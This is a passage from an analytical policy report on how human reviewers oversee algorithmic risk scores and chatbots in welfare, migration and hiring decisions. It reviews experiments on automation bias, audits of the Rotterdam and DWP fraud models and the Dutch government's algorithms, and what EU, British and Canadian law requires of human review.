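The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, nor did it find this selective agreement. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from other citizens in other ways, or may have guessed what the experiment was about.

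Dutch police officers were selective in a different way. In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system and trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. Officers with sound intuition could therefore correct a faulty system's errors, but prejudice could also lead officers to ignore fair recommendations.

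The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

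About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and the researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

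The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, while the generic model led them to prefer men and discriminate against Italians.

They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the professionals without AI, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But a tool whose advice is often rejected can still influence the overall pattern of decisions, unless people reject its discriminatory advice more often than the rest.

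The study gives weaker support to selective agreement. It concludes that people followed the generic model more when it shared their preferences, yet their own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. As for the second, the professionals followed the generic model so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone.

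### Caseworkers and chatbots

Hiring and lending differ from benefits work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, based on mistakes that auditors often find. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

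On average, the chatbot raised accuracy from 49% to 70%. But a comparison of the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion shows that those suggestions did harm.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All (35) | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The easy questions are the most revealing, although there were only four. Most caseworkers could answer them without the chatbot, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain why so many answered wrongly after seeing a wrong suggestion. On the hard questions, they had little knowledge to check the chatbot's suggestions against.

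Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend noticeably on the chatbot's quality. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. This looks more like a habit of agreeing most of the time, without knowing when not to, than blind faith in the chatbot.

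People did slightly better at telling right from wrong advice in *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Participants first got 55% of two-option questions right on their own, then 71% after consulting the model, which alone got 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. Based on the average shifts reported, someone who began undecided would have ended about 69% confident in the model's answer when it was wrong and 82% confident when it was right.

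These participants would have done best by always agreeing, because the model was right three times in four. If a fraud tool's flags were right only one time in four, reviewers who always agreed would pursue all 4,900 honest claimants it flagged.

### Time, information and blame

Time pressure does not seem to explain the chatbot results. Caseworkers who saw suggestions spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, and those who did not spent about 38. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could not check a doubtful answer as a careful caseworker normally would. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance.

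There is less evidence that reviewers go along to avoid blame. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 participants after its experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. This could reflect loyalty as much as fear. It also cannot explain the choices made in the experiment, where no employer was watching.

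Having to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that social accountability reduces automation bias. In an agency, the effect probably depends on which decisions staff must justify. Home Office caseworkers have to explain themselves only when they reject IPIC's recommendation, so disagreement is the choice that exposes them to criticism.

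### Do oversight rules make faulty tools acceptable?

Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

In Green's view, research supports none of these approaches. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official approve the software's decisions without checking them. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Meaningful oversight usually requires officials to understand the software and weigh all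 the other evidence, but experiments suggest that people struggle to do this even when someone explains the software to them.

Green also argues that these rules make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. A promise of human review reassures legislators and the public about software they would otherwise distrust. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee instead of the managers who chose the tool or the company that sold it. His example is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in a risk score but still let judges use it in sentencing, relying on their discretion as the safeguard.

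In the Netherlands, the caseworker's presence similarly spared the childcare benefits model a test against the European restriction on automated decisions.

Green would keep the reviewer but require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and to get approval through a public process before using it. If staff constantly need to override a tool, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

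Some evidence goes against Green's pessimism. He acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which screeners overrode many wrong scores. The later trial by Grimon and Mills also suggests that staff can use a risk score well, and *‘Just like I thought’* suggests that officers could use their discretion to correct faulty recommendations.

Another possible explanation for the judges' record is that a judge who detains more people than a tool recommends understands the prediction but is less willing to accept the risk. An agency could limit the harm from such overrides by requiring a second opinion when staff overrule the software to a claimant's disadvantage, but not when they do so in the claimant's favour.

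Approving a tool in advance has limits. Public scrutiny could have exposed Robodebt's averaging rule but could not reveal that one cleaner's tax record is out of date. An agency also cannot easily prove that its reviewers will catch mistakes until they have tried the tool on real files, so in practice Green's proposal would require a limited trial first.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this as an attempt to remove bias from the oversight. But naming the bias helps only if people who know about it behave differently, and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not have that effect.

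Green has good reason to argue that having an untested reviewer doesn't justify approving a doubtful tool. His evidence is less convincing as proof that review cannot work, because a review's success depends heavily on what the reviewer knows and is free to do.

### Which remedies help?

Studies reviewed by Green found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. In one study, people trusted the software more when it gave explanations, even though those explanations had nothing to do with how it worked. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. The Joint Research Centre's experiment cannot measure the effect of explanations because everyone who had AI advice also saw them.

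An explanation may be more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check. A caseworker can do little with "Income mismatch: high risk", but if she reads "the tax office shows wages from this employer in May", she knows whom to phone. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether word-for-word quotations from the rules would make caseworkers more accurate. They caution that this depends on staff having the time and motivation to read the quotations.

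Training people to distrust the software doesn't seem to be enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Teaching staff the benefit rules looks promising, since caseworkers working alone get only half the questions right. Experience alone doesn't replace this teaching, because years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy in the chatbot experiment.

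Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation has more support. In an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), designs that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation. One of these designs asked for the participant's own answer first. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most. Participants in the *Confirmation bias* study also gave their own answers first and still moved towards wrong advice, so the method does not fully prevent over-reliance. It is also expensive, since the official has to assess the whole file without help. An agency could save money by using it for a random share of cases, or only where the software recommends an adverse decision.

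An agency can use planted test cases to check whether any of these remedies is working. It could add false flags to closed or invented files that it knows to be correct, mix them into the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers clear. The wrong suggestions in the chatbot experiment served much the same purpose, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. If reviewers cleared 15 out of 50 falsely flagged files, the estimated clearance rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. With 150 out of 500, the range would narrow to between 26% and 34%. The test also needs files with real problems, because otherwise reviewers could pass it by clearing everything.

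Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. The Joint Research Centre's participants complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, which left them unable to judge either. Results from planted cases would give reviewers more reliable feedback than ordinary case outcomes, where an honest claimant who gives up counts as a correct flag. Agencies could also tell staff what share of flags are correct (25% in the example) instead of quoting the tool's overall accuracy of 95%.

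### From the laboratory to the office

Working conditions in a trial can matter more than the software. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted follow-up questions for old claims, using the model in some weeks and not in others. The model saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and specialists who compared the drafts without knowing which ones the model had helped with saw no clear difference in quality.

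The specialists also compared the questions the office had originally sent with drafts that officials wrote without AI during the trial. They preferred the trial drafts 56% of the time and the originals 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog to clear, or that they took more care because they were part of a study. Any of these could also make reviewers better at catching mistakes in an experiment than on an ordinary working day.

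Experiments can also make reviewers look worse than they are. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw only the facts the software could use, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not consult a manual. Neither group could phone the person concerned. The screeners in Allegheny County could open the family's original records, so they had a much better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

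A short test also cannot show how habits change over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to use a chatbot less over the course of 14 weeks of real work. Staff who can't choose to ignore a tool, such as one that fills their queue with flagged claims, might instead become more careless or more sceptical, depending on how often they discover that it was wrong.

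## What can an audit of a triage system find, and what does it miss?

An audit of an agency's records could show how reviewers behave after months in the job, which a short experiment cannot. Auditors have mostly examined other things, and have found missing safeguards, unfair models and groups that software flags too often. The main Dutch and British audits did not measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

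What an audit can find depends on what the auditor examines.

| What the auditor examines | A failure this could have revealed | A failure this would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and controls | Australia's job-seeker software, which nobody updated when the law changed | Polish clerks leaving almost every profile as it was |
| Code and training data | The nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare benefits model | The Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule, which was not part of the model |
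| Outcomes by group | Longer waits for Haitian applicants under Canada's spousal tool | Michigan's false fraud findings, if they were equally common in every group |
| Reviewers' behaviour | American officers almost never rejecting a recommendation to detain | Robodebt's averaging rule, which a careful official could have applied perfectly |

### Documents and controls

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own standard before it could test any algorithms, because the Dutch central government had none. It developed the standard for *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it the next year to nine algorithms in use. It looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

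Many of the faults were ordinary management failures. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The justice ministry's migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. The National Office for Identity Data had done the same and could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

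One of the three algorithms that passed helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and makes some of those decisions automatically. The other two match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", although the junior minister for digitisation had promised immediate action. The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

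The court still uses the standard. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a 2026 report by the court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch), lists failure to update an algorithm when regulations change as one of the main risks. An auditor who asked about that risk in Australia could have caught the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments.

But good controls don't guarantee good decisions. One of the nine algorithms awards Dutch housing benefit automatically if an application clearly meets the conditions, and otherwise leaves the decision to an official. The court found weak security around that system but did not report how often the officials decided correctly.

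For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had tried in the past five years. They listed 433, of which 120 were in use. Only 22 of the 433, or 5%, were in the public Algorithm Register. This low share is less alarming because most of the 433 were experiments or had ended, and organisations did not have to register all of them. But even if all 22 were in use, the register covered only 18% of the 120 systems in use.

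The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 (46%) of the 287 systems in use or on trial. They had not assessed the risks of 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. They also could not say whether 42 of the 120 systems in use performed as expected. They rated 30 systems as high-risk, but had not assessed the risks of a third of these. The court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower rating, because the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

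The court did not verify these answers, so the true position could be better or worse. The survey also counted only software that learns from data, so it would have excluded a system like Robodebt, which applied a fixed formula.

The register has grown since then, reaching 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). These counts do not update the 5% figure, because they include non-AI algorithms and local government entries. The junior minister decided against a legal duty to register for the time being, but asked the government's internal auditors to check the completeness and quality of the entries. Quality matters as well as completeness, since the entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check still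 claims that it selects applications better than staff do.

### Opening Rotterdam's model

A register entry cannot show how a model scores different people. To find out, Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the welfare fraud model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021. The city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. Some had to produce bank statements, and others had home visits, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

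Rotterdam handed over the source code and, after months of negotiation, the finished model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising it instead. The chart file turned out to include the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The journalists used them for their tests and decided to delete them after publication. The records did not show which people had broken the rules.

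The model combined 500 decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

The journalists tested the model in two ways. They first ran the real records through it and compared how many people from each group ended up in the riskiest 10%. They then changed one characteristic at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the records, marked everyone as male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. The first test shows which groups the model flags more often, and the second shows whether the characteristic itself is the reason.

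The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the effect therefore came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. For gender, the second test showed the larger effect. Women's real scores were only slightly higher than men's, but when the journalists changed only gender, people were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when listed as women as when listed as men.

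Poor Dutch had a larger effect. When the journalists changed all the language-related entries, people who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as those who spoke it well. Age mattered most, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative training set of the same size would have had about 880, so there was very little evidence for this pattern. Characteristics could matter more in combination than alone. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

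Some of the invented people were unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results, so a quirk of the training records is unlikely to explain the main findings.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not, so about 32% of those the model flagged would have done so. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh, because the Dutch VAT model had a similar success rate and was useful. But a business flagged by the VAT model first got a desk check, whereas a welfare recipient in Rotterdam could get a home visit.

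The journalists could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because they did not know who had actually broken the rules. They also could not see what investigators did with the flags. The city's code included a script to test whether some groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias it could not remove. The city had already changed its selection of variables four times.

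Auditing a simpler tool required less access. More than 100 Dutch municipalities had used a spreadsheet that raised a person's fraud score for things like driving a taxi or living in a poor neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how journalists obtained the spreadsheet through freedom of information requests and reconstructed the calculation. No outside party had validated the weights. The national version ended in 2020, but some municipalities kept using other software with the same formula, and four agreed to stop after the journalists contacted them.

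### Outcomes by group in Britain

The DWP has the outcome data that the journalists in Rotterdam lacked. It first analysed the fairness of its Universal Credit advances model in early 2024 but kept the results secret, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. In its annual report, the department said only that there were no "immediate concerns" about discrimination. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained a fairness analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes similar differences in models the department was still testing.

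Parliament's Public Accounts Committee pressed for more openness, and in July 2025 the department published a new analysis. It covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the other eight. The department could measure age because everyone gives a date of birth.

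The analysis compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then refuse the flagged requests. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests at 0.58 times the rate of the younger group's. The auditors noted that people in over-flagged groups have to find and supply extra evidence even if staff eventually approve their request.

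The DWP judged the results for couples to be good because the model flagged them at 0.83 times the rate for single people, and staff refused their flagged requests at 0.24 times the rate. But these ratios are very different, and two ratios on the same side of 1 don't prove that the model treats a group fairly. Suppose each group makes 1,000 requests, the model flags 100 from single people, and staff refuse 40 of those. At the department's ratios, the model would flag 83 requests from couples and staff would refuse about 8. That leaves 60 single people and 75 couples whom the model flagged without good reason, though the real numbers may differ.

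Both comparisons depend on the caseworkers being right. The department calls their decision the "ultimate safeguard", and also uses it to judge whether the model's flag was correct. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged British claimants are fraudulent, but only 20 of 100 flagged foreign claimants are. If caseworkers refuse all the fraudulent claimants, and also 10 honest foreign ones whose documents look unfamiliar, they refuse 30 people in each group. The model would then appear equally accurate for both. There is no evidence that DWP caseworkers do this, but the department's analysis could not detect it if they did. Hiding the risk score from caseworkers doesn't prevent this, because they still see the documents.

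Inspecting a model's inputs can show whether it uses nationality, but only a comparison of outcomes could reveal the gap between foreign and British claimants. IMA (2026), the monitor of European citizens' rights in Britain, accepted that nationality was not an input after visiting the department and seeing classified information, so outsiders have to take its word for that.

### The British position in 2026

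Nobody knows precisely how much fraud there is among the requests for advances that the model screens. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, the Department for Work and Pensions told MPs in February 2026 that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure this. It estimated that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid out, or up to 7.5%. Staff do check a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, which should give some idea of what it misses. In July the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the committee a letter about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September.

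The department measures fraud and error across benefits by checking samples of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7% a year earlier. For the 38th year, the auditors still found too much fraud and error to give the department's accounts a clean opinion. The overpayment rate covers the whole benefit, so it can't show what any one model contributed.

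The auditors also dispute how the department assigns blame. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show that income. The auditors think these should count as official errors. A model trained on such records could learn to look for unreliable claimants when the real fault was that the department had not used its own data.

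### What auditors have learned about reviewers

The British auditors came closest to examining reviewers in a different programme, Targeted Case Review. Staff and contractors re-examine existing Universal Credit claims that the department has selected, mostly using rules based on signs of error. In 2024–25 they found an error in 20% of these claims and accepted the rest as correct, so they clearly did not treat selection as proof of error.

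The National Audit Office also reported that each reviewer completed an average of 1.07 cases a day in 2024–25, up from 0.57 the year before. Over the same period, the share of cases in which reviewers found an error fell from 24% to 20%. Reviewers may have missed more errors because they were working faster, or the programme may have reached less suspicious claims as it grew from 202,000 reviews to 924,000. An auditor could find out which by asking experienced staff to repeat a sample of reviews from both years.

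The 20% was lower than the 24% the department found when it checked claims at random for its fraud statistics. The department replied that the random checks count any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews look for larger ones. It had separately estimated that targeting raises the chance of finding an error by about 12 percentage points. These figures measure how well the department chooses cases, not how many errors the reviewers missed or wrongly recorded.

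The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, police software that searches number-plate camera data for signs of crime. Officers in a motorway team formally have discretion over its alerts. They decide from experience which ones to follow up, and an alert alone does not entitle them to use their police powers. But the team did not track what happened to its alerts, so the court could not establish how many the officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. The court still found that the police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks it checked.

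None of these audits reported reviewers' accuracy. The court's 2022 and 2024 reports and the Rotterdam investigation also gave no override rates or times per case. The DWP's fairness analysis compared refusal rates between groups but didn't give the rates. Canada's 2023 audit looked at waiting times and at the department's plans to check the tool against officers' decisions. Those checks could show whether the tool and the officers agreed, but not which was right when they differed.

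### Records an auditor would need

An agency that wants auditors to test its reviewers has to start keeping the right records before the audit begins.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The software's recommendation, and the version of the model or rules that produced it | How often reviewers override the software, and whether an update changed this |
| The score, reasons and documents that the reviewer could see | Whether the reviewer had enough information to disagree |
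| When the reviewer opened and closed the file, and which documents they opened | Time per case, and whether the reviewer checked the original evidence |
| The reviewer's decision, with a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Which mistakes reviewers notice |
| Any change by a supervisor | Whether supervisors block overrides in one direction |
| Later evidence, appeals and corrections, with a separate code for people who never replied | Which decisions turned out to be wrong |
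| Second decisions on a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases, by officials who cannot see the first result | How accurate the reviewers and the software are |
| Age, sex, nationality and similar details, stored out of the reviewer's sight where possible | Whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups |

The second officials' decisions matter most, because reviewers who override nearly a quarter of all flags may still miss most of the false ones. The second officials can make mistakes too, so they should be able to contact the claimant or employer instead of just rereading the file.

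Timing records can mislead auditors. A file may stay open while a caseworker waits for someone to return a call, and a quick decision may be right if the evidence is clear. If managers turn the average time into a target, staff will probably adjust their habits to meet it, and the figure will no longer measure how carefully they work.

The agency also has to keep the records long enough for someone to use them. Canada's immigration department deletes Chinook's spreadsheets every day, so an auditor who arrived a month later could read an officer's decision but not the spreadsheet the officer had used.

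## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Rules on automated decisions in the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States all give human reviewers some role. None sets a minimum time per case or specifies how many of the software's mistakes a reviewer must catch. Some depend only on whether a person took part, while others depend on how far the software's output determined the result, so a nominal review can satisfy some rules but not others.

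Suppose an officer at a benefits agency checks claims that a risk model has flagged. When she confirms a flag, the agency stops the payment. She is allowed to open the claimant's documents and reject the flag, but she rarely does, and her screen does not show why the model flagged the claim. She confirms 200 flags a day, which gives her 2.4 minutes per claim if she works eight hours without a break. She has the authority to disagree but lacks the information and probably the time, so her review is nominal.

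### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect, so the best defence for an agency that does this is to argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing.

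The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would let the agency avoid Article 22 because the officer clicks a button. Under the European regulators' guidelines that the Spanish authority quotes, human involvement counts only if the person actually influences the result. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and a claimant would struggle to prove that an officer had no influence, because the agency holds the records of how long she spent on each file and how often she disagreed with the system.

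Under Article 22's exceptions, software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency would normally need the last of these. The GDPR's preamble mentions that such a law could serve to monitor fraud and tax evasion. Such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision.

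A European government can therefore let software stop payments with no officer involved, as long as legislation allows it and recipients can have a person review their case afterwards. An agency without such legislation has the most to gain from a nominal reviewer.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

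The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid the rule by calling its work preparation, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally lacks the details. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

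Under the ruling, people whose claims go to the officer with 200 files no longer have to prove what she was thinking. If her agency stops payment in nearly every flagged case, they can argue that the flag was the decision and that her confirmation merely carried it out.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers an agency that runs its own model. The case involved three parties, and the court worried partly that neither company would have to explain the score. A benefits agency holds both the score and the explanation, so that concern is weaker, but the claimant loses the payment either way.

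The court also did not say how often a reviewer must disagree before the score stops being decisive. If the officer rejected 2% of flags, the comparison with SCHUFA would be strong, but at 30% it would be much weaker. A low rejection rate could also mean that nearly all the flags were correct, so a court would have to decide whether to look at the figures alone or at how she did her work.

In the Dutch childcare benefits model, a high score usually delayed a family's payment but did not determine whether they qualified. If going without the money for several months counts as a "similarly significant" effect, Article 22 could apply to the model's selection of families for review. The SCHUFA judgment supports a broad reading of "decision" but does not establish whether such a delay is significant enough.

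### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires that whoever oversees the software be able to do so properly. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits, assess the risks posed by migrants or examine visa and asylum applications.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any situation and stop the system safely. The agency has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of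 Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

For remote biometric identification systems, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement in migration, border control and asylum if they consider a second check disproportionate.

The 200-file officer has the authority the Act requires. But if the software doesn't show why it flagged a file, she can hardly interpret the flag correctly, so its supplier would probably fall short of the Act's requirements. The supplier could reply that the Act requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that a training course on the model's typical errors is enough. Article 14 does not mention caseloads, but "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, since training is of little use to someone who cannot apply it.

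The duty on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a supplier could simply put a warning in the manual.

None of these oversight duties applies yet to benefits and migration systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

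| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New high-risk systems in the areas the Act lists, including migration and public benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as its visa database, if they were on the market or in use before 2 August 2027 |

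The first date comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The other two come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. An older system loses its extra time if someone significantly changes its design after the rules begin to apply.

This timetable rewards agencies for launching early. A benefits agency that introduces its model in November 2027 could wait until August 2030 to comply, while one that introduces the same model a month later might have to comply at once. Until their agency has to comply, the officer's claimants must rely mainly on Article 22.

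### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under the new articles, a decision counts as made by software alone if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

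A click alone is therefore not enough. The officer with 200 files would probably not meet the requirement, because she relies on a profile she cannot examine and seldom looks at anything else. The agency could argue that she is free to open the documents and sometimes rejects a flag. The Act does not specify whether a chance to get involved counts if the officer rarely uses it. The DWP staff who review benefit advances are in a much better position, because they do not see the risk score and have to judge the request on other evidence.

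The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, explains that the old Article 22 applied only where there was "no human involvement". The test is now whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, so an agency that still followed the older wording could wrongly treat any reviewer as sufficient.

Failing the British test also has milder consequences than failing the European one. Britain now generally allows software alone to make significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The agency must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. So if the officer's review fails the test, her agency can usually keep the model but must offer a real review to those who ask. That protects people who read the letter and reply, but many of those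 affected in Robodebt and in Michigan did not.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases the required human involvement on a system's impact level. An algorithmic impact assessment places each system on one of four levels. At levels 1 and 2, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene.

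IRCC rated its visitor visa tool at level 2. The directive does not require an officer to make every final decision at that level, but IRCC promises that one will.

Whether the agency needs the 200-file officer at all depends on the rating. The agency might choose level 2 because it can later pay back a benefit it wrongly stopped. A family that loses its home while it waits would call the harm severe and hard to reverse, which points to level 3 or 4. The agency fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has considerable influence over the rating.

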